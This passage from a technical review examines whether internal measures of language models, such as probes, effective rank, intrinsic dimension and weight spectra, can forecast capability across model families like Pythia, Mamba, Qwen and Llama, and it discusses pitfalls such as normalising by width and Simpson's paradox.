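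The training objective can distort these counts. Suppose a feature has length $c$ in model B and its latent's activation is fixed at 1. The best decoder length $x$ minimises $(c - x)^2 + \lambda x$, so $x = c - \lambda/2$, or zero if $c$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of length 1 gets a decoder length of 0.8, but one of length 0.15 gets zero. If A represents that second feature strongly, its latent looks exclusive to A. Family B would lose features like this just because its hidden states are smaller, so the researcher has to rescale both models' hidden states first.

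The penalty is also the same for one shared latent as for two separate latents, one per model, that are active on the same tokens. Only the limited size of the dictionary discourages the crosscoder from storing a shared feature twice, and storing it twice would make the models look more different than they are. If the number of active latents is fixed instead, a shared latent takes up one of that number where two separate latents would take up two, so training may merge features that merely tend to occur together.

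A universal SAE encodes the hidden state of one model at a time and must reconstruct the states of all the models from it. If only model B represents a feature, the SAE can reconstruct that feature from model A's state only to the extent that A's state predicts it. This should favour shared features even more.

One way to measure these distortions is to train the same crosscoder on two Pythia models that differ only in their seed, as Wang and colleagues did with separate SAEs. The number of latents that seem exclusive to one model is the number to expect from a comparison of Pythia with Mamba if architecture made no difference.

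For a forecast, a more basic problem is that the unit of measurement depends on which models the dictionary was trained on. Pythia's count in a Pythia–Mamba dictionary may differ from its count in a Pythia–RWKV dictionary, because different features compete for the latents. Adding a new family means either retraining, which changes the values already used in the fit, or freezing the latents and fitting only a new decoder. A frozen dictionary can't contain features that only the new family has, which a held-out-family test would need.

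### Where in the network a probe can read the answer

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small models from scratch on three tasks, which removes differences in developers' recipes. The designs were a transformer, Mamba, its successor Mamba-2, and two recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU. Each had 4 layers and a width of 128. They learned from sequences of 40 tokens and had to give a running answer at every position:

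- for parity, whether the number of ones so far is odd (2 possible answers);
- for the permutation group S₃, the order of three objects after all the swaps and rotations so far (6 answers);
- for bracket matching, how many brackets are currently open (11 answers).

Jiang then trained linear probes to predict the correct answer from each layer, and corrected their accuracy for chance. The table shows some of these scores alongside the models' own accuracy on sequences of 120 tokens, three times the training length. Probe scores are averages over four seeds.

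| | Transformer | Mamba | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, probe on layer 3 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Parity, accuracy at length 120 | 67% | 77% | 100% |
| Permutations, probe on layer 3 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Permutations, accuracy at length 120 | 42% | 48% | 100% |
| Brackets, probe on layer 1 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Brackets, accuracy at length 120 | 37% | 52% | 62% |

Probes can decode the bracket count from the transformer's first layer, but only from the second layer in Mamba and the LSTM. On parity, the transformer has the highest average score at layer 3, but its four seeds ranged from 0.27 to 0.95. On permutations, scores for the transformer and Mamba rise at about the same rate across layers. By the last layer, all probe scores for the three architectures are above 0.9.

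On parity and brackets, the ranking by probe score is the exact reverse of the ranking by accuracy on long sequences, but the GRU doesn't fit this pattern. On parity, the GRU and the LSTM both reach 100% at length 120, yet the GRU's layer-3 probe score is 0.82 and the LSTM's is 0.20. Fitting ability to middle-layer probe scores on some of these architectures would therefore help little in predicting the ability of the others.

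Larger models show a similar difference on brackets. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M to count open brackets in Python code. The probe came within a point of its best score 55% of the way through Pythia's layers and 83% of the way through Mamba's. In Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B without fine-tuning, the best layers for bracket depth were layer 3 of 24 and layer 24 of 49. The best scores were almost the same, at 73% and 76%. Reading every model at 0.44 of its depth would therefore use a layer near Mamba's best but well past Pythia's. Neither model's hidden states gave much information about parity or permutations, so this test covers only brackets.

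Jiang presents the layer pattern as a motivating observation, not a result. Predictions based on it for three new tasks, with the criteria fixed in advance, failed on all three. The training target matters at least as much as the architecture. Some of the small transformers learned to report the type of the innermost open bracket, and others learned to count open brackets on the same inputs. A layer-3 probe for bracket type scored 96% in the transformers that reported types and 54% in those that counted (chance is 50%). In Mamba, the scores were 80% and 50%.

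Differences in training progress can also look like effects of architecture. In a first pass at 1.4 billion parameters, a probe for the innermost bracket scored near chance in one Pythia model and 81% in one Mamba model, but the two models had reached different accuracy on the task itself. When Jiang probed both at the same task accuracy, and again at the end of training, all the scores were between 84% and 87%. Comparing families at equal capability is therefore fairer, but few surveys of released models can do it.

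Software can also introduce errors without warning. Mamba's code returns a layer's output separately from the hidden state that the output is about to update. A researcher who stores only the hidden state gets the state from one layer earlier, which differs from the correct one by about 31% in the middle of the network and more than 90% at either end. For Pythia, a standard library returns the last hidden state after an extra normalisation step.

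Some researchers delete a probe's direction and use the effect to measure how much a model depends on the information. Jiang found that this measure fails in every design, because a new probe trained after the deletion is about as accurate as the old one. Removing up to 256 directions worked better. On parity, this reduced above-chance accuracy by 71% in Pythia-160M and 89% in Mamba-130M, while removing as many random directions reduced it by 1–2%. But the results varied between seeds by 35 percentage points for Pythia and 19 for Mamba, so the gap between the two models could easily be noise.

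### Similar representations and unequal retrieval

If two models represent texts in nearly the same way, we might expect them to have similar abilities, and any metric computed from those representations to mean the same thing in both. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, a preprint by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), tested the first expectation on Pythia, Mamba and RWKV-4 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters.

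To measure similarity, they compared nearest neighbours among 1,024 text snippets, much as Wolfram and Schein did, and kept the most similar pair of layers. Similarity rose with model size in all three pairings of families and passed 0.7, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. That chance level does not account for the search over layer pairs, which favours deeper models.

To measure ability, they hid short facts in filler text and asked for one of them at the end. With 16 facts in a text of 1,900 tokens and the target near the beginning, Pythia gave the exact answer 34.5% of the time, Mamba 5% and RWKV never, all at about 2.8 billion parameters. In a larger rerun, Pythia scored 32 points higher than Mamba. The order was the same in all ten comparisons at matched size, though the gaps were smaller in the other comparisons. Distance explains part of Mamba's lower recall. Mamba-1.4B recalled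 6.5% of facts from early in the text and 32.6% from late in it, while Pythia-2.8B recalled about 45% from either place.

Across 74 pairs of models from different families, pairs with more similar representations tended to have larger gaps in retrieval accuracy, with a rank correlation of +0.48. The correlation was still +0.30 after Chen and colleagues controlled for model size. If similar representations went with similar ability, it would be negative.

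The positive sign probably reflects model size rather than harm from similarity. Small models of every design do badly at this task, so the performance gaps between them are small, and their representations are less alike. Larger models have more similar representations, but only Pythia among them retrieves well, so the gaps are larger. A single adjustment for size may not remove this effect entirely.

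The number of independent observations is also much smaller than 74. The three pairings contributed 30, 24 and 20 pairs, consistent with six Pythia models, five Mamba models and four RWKV models. Each model would then appear in nine to eleven pairs, so one unusual model could shift many points, and the reported p-values (below 0.0001 before the size adjustment and 0.009 after it) are too low.

Another experiment in the preprint shows that high similarity can occur without learning. Chen and colleagues trained small hybrid models with a recurrent part and an attention layer, and measured how similarly the two parts represented the input. Similarity was 0.58 with random weights and 0.28 in the models that solved the task, although they had predicted that successful models would score higher. Two parts with random weights can have similar representations just because they read the same tokens.

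One clear counterexample, even from a single preprint on one retrieval task, is enough to show that similarity doesn't guarantee equal ability, but not that similarity is useless for predicting broader capabilities. Chen and colleagues chose the task because a fixed-size state should, in theory, perform poorly on it, and they argue for combining attention with such a state. They note that hybrids and pure transformers score about the same on benchmarks with short texts. Their evidence on released models is observational and covers only models of up to 3 billion parameters.

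The result still matters for forecasts that extend from transformers to other architectures. Suppose a forecaster fitted retrieval accuracy to an internal metric on Pythia models alone, and Mamba-2.8B had the same metric value as Pythia-2.8B. The forecast for Mamba-2.8B would be about 35%, but its measured score was 5%. Adding a few Mamba models to the fit would reveal the error, but the new forecast could still be wrong for a family with another kind of memory.

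## Surveys of released models from many families

Most public models have no matched model in another family. A survey computes the same internal metric on each of these models, despite their many differences, and compares the values with benchmark scores. This can't show which difference causes a gap between two families, but a forecaster mainly needs to know whether the gap exists, and surveys are a direct way to find out.

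### Three statistics on eight models

Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, profiled eight instruction-tuned models: five sizes of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion, and Mistral-7B. They ran 100 texts through each model, cut off after 20, 30 and so on up to 150 tokens, and computed three statistics at each length:

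- the entropy of the next-token prediction, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size;
- the effective rank of the last layer's hidden states, using the entropy formula on the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix (the squared version);
- the participation ratio of the same eigenvalues.

They divided the last two by the number of eigenvalues, so every statistic lies between 0 and 1. Each model's profile is its lowest entropy and its highest effective rank and participation ratio across all the lengths.

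They then correlated the profiles with leaderboard scores on MMLU-Pro (knowledge), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and IFEval (instruction following). All nine correlations are negative, from about −0.32 to −0.75. Only the correlation between entropy and BIG-Bench Hard is statistically significant (p = 0.03, before adjusting for the nine tests). Seven of the nine lie between −0.65 and −0.75, so the pattern may well be real, but eight models are too few to establish it.

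The better models appear to be more certain of the next token and to use a smaller share of their available directions, but model size could explain much of this. The entropy statistic has a correlation of −0.85 with the logarithm of the parameter count. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy weakened from −0.80 to −0.29 when Chakraborty and colleagues controlled for size. Five of the eight models are from the Qwen2.5 family, so the correlations mostly describe that family.

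The best evidence for the two rank statistics comes from a task that Chakraborty and colleagues built, in which a model continues a string of symbols such as DYDYDY. Models with lower effective rank and participation ratio scored higher, with partial rank correlations of −0.82 and −0.90 after controlling for size. However, they designed the task with compact representations in mind, and its scoring ignores symbol order, so DDY gets full marks when the answer is DYD. The ten worked examples in each prompt also came from the same file as the test questions. On an established bracket-closing task, the rank correlation between effective rank and score was weaker, at −0.55 after controlling for size (p = 0.16).

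The profiles order models well but don't give reliable absolute values. Across three text collections, a model's participation ratio changed by up to a factor of three, but the order of the models by effective rank hardly changed (rank correlations of 0.88 to 1.00). Ten texts were too few even to order the models, as the order by participation ratio at ten texts had a correlation of 0.05 with the order at 1,000. Using the lowest effective rank over the text lengths instead of the highest partly reversed the order, with a correlation of −0.31. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore advise comparing absolute values only under a fixed protocol.

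In the middle layers of all eight models, both rank statistics fall to about their minimum, so nearly all the variance lies along one direction. Chakraborty and colleagues interpret this as a bottleneck where the model compresses what it has read. At least for the Llama models, a simpler explanation may be the oversized hidden state at the start marker. Gahtan and colleagues found that this state is about 310 times the usual length in Llama-3.1-8B. In 100 texts of 100 tokens, start markers of that length would be 1% of the tokens but account for about 99.9% of the variance. The effective rank would then be close to 1 whatever the other 9,900 tokens contained. Chakraborty and colleagues did check for outliers by capping the five hidden-state dimensions with the most variance, but their main values come from the last layer, where this outlier problem is much milder.

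### Dividing by width can reverse the sign

Larger models are usually wider and usually score higher, so dividing a count of directions by width can by itself produce a negative correlation with capability. If all eight models used the same number of directions, that number divided by width would have a correlation of −0.95 with the logarithm of the parameter count.

Chakraborty and colleagues found weaker correlations with size, −0.41 for effective rank and −0.51 for the participation ratio. The raw counts must therefore differ between models, but they could still rise, fall or stay flat with size. The published profiles use only the divided values, so they don't show whether the division makes the correlations negative.

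The divisor can be smaller than the model's width. With 100 texts cut off after 20 tokens, there are only 2,000 tokens, so the divisor is 2,000 for Mistral-7B, which has a width of 4,096. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, it is the full width of 896.

Dividing by width can't explain every gap, though. Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B score about the same on BIG-Bench Hard, but the Qwen model has a much lower effective rank and participation ratio, even after dividing by width. Mistral is twice as wide, so the ratio between the two models would be about twice as large without the division.

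A study of context compression shows how the sign can flip within one set of models. In context compression, one language model (the compressor) turns a passage into a few vectors called memory tokens, and a second model rebuilds the text from them. In *When Less is More* (2026), researchers at Tsinghua University, Baidu and Xi'an Jiaotong University trained compressors from Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. They tested how well the compressors preserve facts by using passages with deliberate errors, such as Einstein being born in France, and asking about them afterwards. A compressor that relies on its own knowledge tends to change France back to Germany.

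They also measured the effective rank of the memory tokens. The table gives the results, along with the accuracy on altered facts when the passage was compressed to a sixteenth of its length in tokens.

| Compressor | Width | Effective rank | Rank / width | Accuracy on altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 857 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 1,033 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 1,067 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
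| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 1,134 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 1,169 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 975 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 1,073 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 4,096 | 1,149 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 8,192 | 1,194 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Within each family, the effective rank rises with every step in size while its ratio to width falls. Dividing by width therefore reverses the sign of any rank correlation with effective rank computed within one family. The sign also changes across all nine compressors from both families, where accuracy has a rank correlation of −0.71 with the raw effective rank and +0.73 with the ratio. From the same matrices, one researcher could conclude that compact memories preserve facts better, and another that memories which fill their space do.

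*When Less is More* mainly uses the raw rank and argues that larger compressors spread their memory over too many directions. Chakraborty and colleagues use the divided rank and conclude that larger models are more compact. The two studies can't settle this disagreement because they measured different things. *When Less is More* measured memory tokens, which come from training a model to compress, and computed their effective rank from the singular values instead of the squares.

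The right divisor would have to be estimated separately for each metric, because it depends on the matrix and the formula. In the table, the effective rank grows roughly as width to a power between 0.05 and 0.3, so dividing even by the square root of width overcorrects. But Jha and Reagen's soft rank for feed-forward blocks grew almost in proportion to the inner width, so dividing by width is about right for that metric.

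Comparing models of equal width avoids the problem. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-11B both have a width of 4,096, and their effective ranks differ by only 1.3%. Their accuracies differ much more, at 0.81 and 0.70. This mismatch is as bad for a forecast as finding different effective ranks in models with similar accuracies.

Entropy raises a milder version of the same question. Mistral-7B's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and Qwen2.5's has about 152,000. If both models had an entropy of 2 nats, dividing by the log of vocabulary size would give 0.193 and 0.168, a 15% difference that comes only from the vocabularies. The division also doesn't remove the effect of how finely each tokenizer splits the text.

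### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is not defined in terms of a model's width. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) estimated it for 28 open models, including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Gemma models. They gave each model multiple-choice questions and used the hidden states at the last token, where the model predicts its answer. Most estimates fell between 5 and 37, although the models' widths ranged from 768 to 4,096.

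A metric that stays in the same range at any model width is easier to pool because nobody has to choose a divisor, but it also has to distinguish strong models from weak ones. In the Llama family, models with a lower intrinsic dimension in the last layer tended to be more accurate, though the strength of the relation varied a lot between datasets. The correlation disappeared when Joshi and colleagues included every model that beat the baseline accuracy, and they describe last-layer intrinsic dimension as a very weak proxy. A family effect would also produce this pattern, because a relation with a different baseline in each family can vanish when the families are mixed.

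Noise could have the same result. One of their three estimators was TwoNN, which uses the ratio of each point's two nearest-neighbour distances. In theory, the median ratio is $2^{1/d}$ for an intrinsic dimension of $d$:

| Intrinsic dimension | Median distance ratio |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.149 |
| 10 | 1.072 |
| 30 | 1.023 |
| 37 | 1.019 |

An error of less than half a percent in the median ratio can change a dimension estimate from 30 to 37. Joshi and colleagues also used estimators based on more distant neighbours to reduce sensitivity to noise, but they still list noisy estimates as a major limitation.

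The most consistent finding is that the intrinsic dimension of the feed-forward blocks' outputs rises through the early layers, peaks somewhere in the middle and then falls. Joshi and colleagues also applied each model's final step to its intermediate hidden states, to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. On the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, the sharpest rise in accuracy always came after the peak in intrinsic dimension. The researchers call this a correlation, and it doesn't provide a number for comparing two families.

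### The middle-heavy profile in 58 models

The largest survey counts linear dimensions instead. Kim (2026), in *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, scanned 58 open models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, from 14 families. For each layer, he counted how many principal components are needed to reconstruct the activations inside the feed-forward block with an average cosine similarity of 0.99. He then divided the count by the block's inner width.

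This count is much larger than the nearest-neighbour estimates, although both are called intrinsic dimension. For Qwen2.5-3B, it averages about 6,700 components per layer, or 61% of the inner width. The two studies measure different activations, but most of the gap probably comes from the method, because linear counts are much higher than nearest-neighbour estimates on curved data.

In 76% of the models, the middle third of the layers needs a larger share of its width than the outer thirds. The exceptions are mostly small models and families whose profiles are flat across layers, such as OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Mistral. The middle-heavy shape is a result of training, because an untrained copy of Qwen2.5-3B needed about 91% of the width on average and did not have it. The shape is also stable across texts. For Qwen3-8B, profiles from five English collections and one Chinese collection correlated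 with each other at 0.94 or higher, although the Chinese text raised the average share by 0.064, nearly uniformly across layers.

To compare models, Kim reduced each profile to one number, the standard deviation of the share across layers:

$$\sigma_{99} = \operatorname{std}_l\!\left(\frac{d_{l}}{D_l}\right)$$

Here $d_l$ is the count for layer $l$ and $D_l$ is the block's inner width. If all of a model's layers need the same share of their inner width, its $\sigma_{99}$ is zero. Across the evaluated models, $\sigma_{99}$ ranges from about 0.06 to 0.21.

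The model's family accounts for about half of the variance in $\sigma_{99}$. Some of that is expected by chance, since dividing 58 random numbers into 14 groups would account for about 23% of their variance on average. Half is still much more than that, and the families differ systematically. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters lie between 0.18 and 0.21, while Llama models lie between 0.08 and 0.11.

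Kim also gives the average score on five standard benchmarks for four of the models, so $\sigma_{99}$ can be compared at similar capability.

| Model | Average score | $\sigma_{99}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.2 | 0.192 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.6 | 0.124 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.4 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.5 | 0.188 |

The last three models score within about a point of each other, but Qwen2.5-3B's $\sigma_{99}$ is 1.8 times Llama-3-8B's. The two Qwen models have nearly the same $\sigma_{99}$, but their scores differ by almost six points. A fit of scores to $\sigma_{99}$ would mostly capture whether a model is a Qwen model.

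The value also depends on how long the developer trained the model. Kim tracked 21 training runs through their published checkpoints. In 20 of them $\sigma_{99}$ rose at first, but in 10 it later fell by more than 10%, including OLMo-2-7B, where it fell by 53%. BLOOM-7B1 peaked at 0.200, higher than Qwen3-8B, though BLOOM models are weak for their size. Training after the main run matters less. It changed $\sigma_{99}$ by at most 10% in the cases he measured, except in a Llama model that DeepSeek had retrained to imitate its R1 model, where $\sigma_{99}$ fell by 26%.

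Still, a profile contains useful information about the model it came from. Kim used the profiles to shrink four models, giving each layer a feed-forward block as wide as its count, and then trained the smaller versions to imitate the originals. These did better than versions with the same total size spread evenly over the layers, by 2.3 and 2.5 points for the two Qwen models, 0.9 for Gemma and 0.5 for Llama.

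One of his control experiments tests whether that information carries over to another family. He scaled Qwen3-8B's profile to Llama-3-8B's total size and used it to shrink the Llama model. The result scored 60.5, compared with 61.7 for Llama's own profile and 60.9 for the even spread. The scores come from single training runs and the gaps are small, but the borrowed profile did no better than the even spread.

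The counting rule also matters, because two rules can agree closely in one model family and disagree badly in another. A common alternative to the cosine rule counts the components needed to reach a fixed share of the variance. Kim compared the two rules after adjusting them to the same total width. Their correlation was 0.975 across the layers of Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.31 in Gemma-3-4B, because in each of two middle layers a single direction holds almost all the variance. For one of these layers, the variance rule kept 128 units and the cosine rule kept more than 8,000.

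### Predicting quality from the weights alone

A researcher who works only with a model's weights needs no texts, so differences in tokenizer and text position largely drop out. The usual starting point is a weight matrix $W$ and the eigenvalues of $W^{\top}W$, which are the squares of its singular values. In trained networks, a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, and the number of eigenvalues of size $u$ falls off slowly, roughly as a power law:

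$$\rho(u) \propto u^{-\alpha} \quad \text{for } u > u_{\min}$$

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed a theory of training around these heavy tails. In 2021, Martin and colleagues reported that several such metrics, including $\alpha$ multiplied by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, strongly predicted the quality of vision models when averaged over a network's layers. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) reports that this held for comparisons within a group of models, but a pooled forecast needs comparisons between families.

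The power-law fit is also sensitive to $u_{\min}$, the point where the researcher chooses to start the tail. The tail of a real matrix may follow a power law with an exponential cutoff, $u^{-\alpha}e^{-\lambda u}$. On logarithmic axes, its slope is $-(\alpha + \lambda u)$, which gets steeper as $u$ grows. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the slope is −2.1 at $u = 1$ and −4 at $u = 20$. Two groups that start the tail at different points could then report quite different exponents for the same matrix. The problem is worse for narrow models, because a matrix of width 768 has at most 768 eigenvalues and perhaps only a few dozen in its tail.

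Wilson and colleagues point out that the tail metrics lacked a rigorous statistical justification, and they propose a measure that doesn't need a power law. They start from the marginal likelihood, a Bayesian measure of how well a network's learned features account for its training targets. Its negative logarithm is the free energy, so a lower value should mean a better model. Under their assumptions, they can calculate it from the final layer's weights alone. Their formula has a setting $\lambda$ for the strength of regularisation (a different quantity from the $\lambda$ above), and at its best value the formula reduces to

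$$F = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{A}{G} + \text{constant},$$

where $A$ is the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues and $G$ is their geometric mean. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the first term is zero. For eigenvalues of 4, 2, 1 and 1, it is 0.09. Replacing the last 1 with 0.01 raises it to 0.60, so a single very weak direction can dominate the result.

They report that this number predicts test accuracy for vision models, Pythia and Qwen3.5, but they plot the three groups separately. Mixing them would be risky because, in the derivation, several terms drop out of the formula only when the models were trained on the same data. The Pythia models were all trained on the Pile, but a Pythia model and a Qwen model were trained on different data.

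Language models also break two assumptions behind the derivation. The first is that the final layer reproduces the training targets exactly, but language models never get close to zero loss. The second is that the network has fewer outputs than hidden dimensions, but Pythia-12B has about 50,000 outputs, one for each token in its vocabulary, and a width of 5,120. Wilson and colleagues derive a second version for this case. They acknowledge that it doesn't directly allow comparisons between models of different width, but find that it correlates surprisingly well with quality across widths. For language models, then, the argument for this measure rests on observed correlations within families.

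Experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues give a reason for caution about such correlations. They studied the unembedding matrix, which is a language model's final layer, and found that the link between its effective rank and loss mostly disappeared under matched training settings. Effective rank and free energy should largely change together, because a flat spectrum has a high effective rank and a low free energy. Nobody seems to have repeated their test with free energy.

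A random matrix with ten times as many rows as columns has nearly equal eigenvalues, and its free energy is only about 0.03 above the minimum, so an untrained model would look excellent by this formula. This doesn't contradict the theory, which applies only to trained networks, but it means that a low free energy, like a high effective rank, can come from either a good trained model or an untrained one.

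### Shape and readable content

Effective rank, intrinsic dimension and weight spectra describe the shape of a model's representations or weights, while a probe measures whether a classifier can read particular information from the hidden states. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that shape is the better thing to measure. They point out that a model may store information in a form that its later layers can use but a probe can't read, and that the participation ratio and effective rank don't depend on a classifier.

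This is a fair criticism of probes, but when comparing families, it is a bigger problem that measures such as effective rank depend on the shape of the hidden states. If a model stretches its hidden states and later layers undo the stretch, the effective rank changes but the score of an unpenalised linear probe does not. Different developers have no reason to end up with the same stretch, so family effects are probably larger in shape than in the content a probe can read.

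*When Less is More* removed the weakest directions from the memory tokens of the Qwen3-8B compressor, which brought the spread of their singular values close to that of the 4B compressor. The 8B compressor's score for preserving who did what in a passage rose from 73% to 75%, still below the 4B compressor's 82%. The paper concludes that two memories with similar effective rank may not use the same directions or rebuild the text equally well.

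The evidence from probes on released models is encouraging but limited. Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness probes, read at the last token, scored within about 0.01 of each other on Llama, Qwen and Gemma, while $\sigma_{99}$ differs by a factor of nearly two between Llama and Qwen models of similar capability. However, the two measures have different units, and good probes all score just below 1. A probe that scores about 0.96 on every family has a small family effect, but its scores also leave little room to distinguish more capable models from less capable ones.

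Joshi and colleagues' readout from intermediate layers gives a percentage of correct answers, which means the same thing for all 28 models. At the last layer, though, the readout is simply the model's own answer. The closer a readout comes to the capability a forecaster cares about, the easier it is to compare across families, but the more it resembles an ordinary benchmark. Any advantage over a benchmark would have to come from the intermediate layers, if they contain information about a model's abilities that its answers don't reveal.

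## Testing whether a forecast fitted across families holds

Researchers who survey released models often report one correlation across all of them. A forecaster can't rely on it alone, because a metric can correlate strongly with capability across families and still be misleading within each family.

### Simpson's paradox

Suppose a forecaster has an internal metric and a capability score for three models from each of two families. The numbers are invented. The last column shows each model's predicted capability score, using the single line that best fits all six models.

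| Model | Metric | Capability | Pooled prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.2 | 32 | 28 |
| A2 | 0.3 | 30 | 32 |
| A3 | 0.4 | 28 | 36 |
| B1 | 0.6 | 52 | 44 |
| B2 | 0.7 | 50 | 48 |
| B3 | 0.8 | 48 | 52 |

Within each family, capability falls by 2 points for every 0.1 rise in the metric, so the correlation is exactly −1. Across all six models, the correlation is about +0.85 because family B has higher values of both the metric and capability. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If B's developer releases a model with a metric of 0.9, the line fitted to all six models predicts a capability of 56, while the line fitted to family B alone predicts 46.

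The pooled slope is a weighted average of two slopes:

$$\beta_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\beta_{\text{between}} + (1-w)\,\beta_{\text{within}}$$

Here $\beta_{\text{between}}$ is the slope through the family averages, $\beta_{\text{within}}$ is the slope inside the families, and $w$ is the share of the metric's variation that lies between families. In the example these are 50, −20 and 0.86, which gives a pooled slope of 40. If a metric has no family effect, the two slopes should agree, so comparing them is a quick first check. The check is weak when there are few families. With only two, the line through the family averages always fits perfectly.

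*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tests whether the similarity of two African languages inside a model predicts how well the model transfers a skill from one to the other. For finding names in text, one similarity measure had rank correlations of +0.60, +0.37 and +0.51 with the transfer score in three different models, each tested on 132 language pairs. When all 396 points were pooled, the correlation reversed to −0.18. AfriBERTa had by far the highest average similarity but the lowest average transfer score, and this difference between models outweighed the positive trend within each.

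Pooling can also hide a relation. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) compares languages instead of model families, but the arithmetic is the same. When the languages were pooled, angular dispersion, a statistic of the hidden states, had a correlation of +0.30 with the quantity of interest, and effective rank had a correlation of −0.01. After controlling for language, the correlations were +0.06 and −0.13. These are all weak, but anyone who screened the two metrics by their pooled values would have kept angular dispersion, even though effective rank had the stronger correlation after controlling for language.

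### Twenty-six metrics on five sizes of Pythia

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) have many values per model, where surveys usually have one, so they could calculate how much of each metric's variation came from the choice of model. They studied circuits, which are small subsets of a network's connections that are enough to perform a task. The task was copying, in which the model has to produce "D" after a text of the form "A B C D … A B C". They extracted circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using an automated method that removes connections with little effect on the answer. They did this three times each for rare, common and very common tokens.

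For 60 of these circuits they computed 26 metrics. Some describe the circuit's structure, some its performance and some the model's hidden states. They then divided each metric's variance between the model, the frequency of the tokens, the repetition and an unexplained remainder:

| Metric | Model | Token frequency | Repetition | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's connections in the circuit | 99.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.4% |
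| Layer where the prediction settles | 94.4% | 3.0% | under 0.1% | 2.6% |
| Circuit accuracy | 93.0% | 3.0% | under 0.1% | 3.9% |
| Performance the circuit retains | 75.1% | 4.3% | 0.4% | 20.2% |
| Completeness | 1.8% | 3.6% | 6.3% | 88.4% |

Which model a circuit came from accounted for at least 75% of the variance in every metric except completeness. Strong pooled correlations mostly disappeared within individual models. For example, the correlation between a circuit's size (as a share of the model) and the share of its connections that appear for every token frequency was 0.96 across all circuits but averaged 0.01 within a model. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that pooled correlations reversed or vanished in 47 of 80 pairs of structural and performance metrics, and in 66 of 80 structural and hidden-state pairs.

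The five models are different sizes from one family, so the result is not a family effect. It is also less damaging to forecasts than it looks, because forecasters need the relation between sizes, which can be real even if nothing correlates within a size. Within one model, capability barely changes, and the circuits differ only in their tokens and in chance variation from the extraction. The result does show that 60 circuits are not 60 independent pieces of evidence. The correlation of 0.96 rests on five models, which Bayat Makou and colleagues say are too few to separate size from everything that changes with it, such as accuracy on the task.

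The same dependence can inflate a cross-validation score. Bayat Makou and colleagues predicted how much performance a circuit retains from one structural metric, leaving out one circuit at a time, and got an R² of 0.41 over all 60 circuits. Within single models, the best structural metric did worse than guessing the average in three of the five models, though each had only 12 circuits. When one circuit is left out, 11 others from the same model stay in the fit, so a metric can score well just by indicating which model a circuit came from. Leaving out one Qwen model while keeping other Qwen models in the fit creates the same problem.

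### A signal that picks the wrong model

A metric may also predict one thing well but be a poor guide to the decision at hand. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, using small networks trained on molecular, protein and drug-response data. They wanted to choose the network that would do best on data unlike its training data, such as molecules with unfamiliar structures.

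The usual way to choose is by validation loss, the error on held-back data that resemble the training data. Their alternative was an internal metric based on the squared activations in each layer:

$$P = \max_{\mathcal{B}} \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\lVert A_{\ell,\mathcal{B}}\rVert_F^2}{|\mathcal{B}|\,w_\ell}$$

$A_{\ell,\mathcal{B}}$ holds the activations of layer $\ell$ on a batch $\mathcal{B}$ of training examples, $w_\ell$ is the layer's width and $L$ is the number of layers. Lower values of the measure should be better. The paper motivates the measure with a proven bound on how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights, but that bound doesn't include the division by width. The paper adds the division to compare networks with widths from 64 to 512, and notes that it can change the order of networks with different widths. For example, if one network has a squared activation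 of 100 per example at width 64 and another has 300 at width 512, the first has the lower raw value, but the second has the lower value after division (0.59 against 1.56). The paper doesn't test whether the division helps.

Before the first main run, the researchers fixed the datasets, the number of repetitions, the range of training settings and the exact metric in a file, and stored a hash of that file with every result. Each repetition trained 48 networks with different settings, and every selection rule chose from the same 48.

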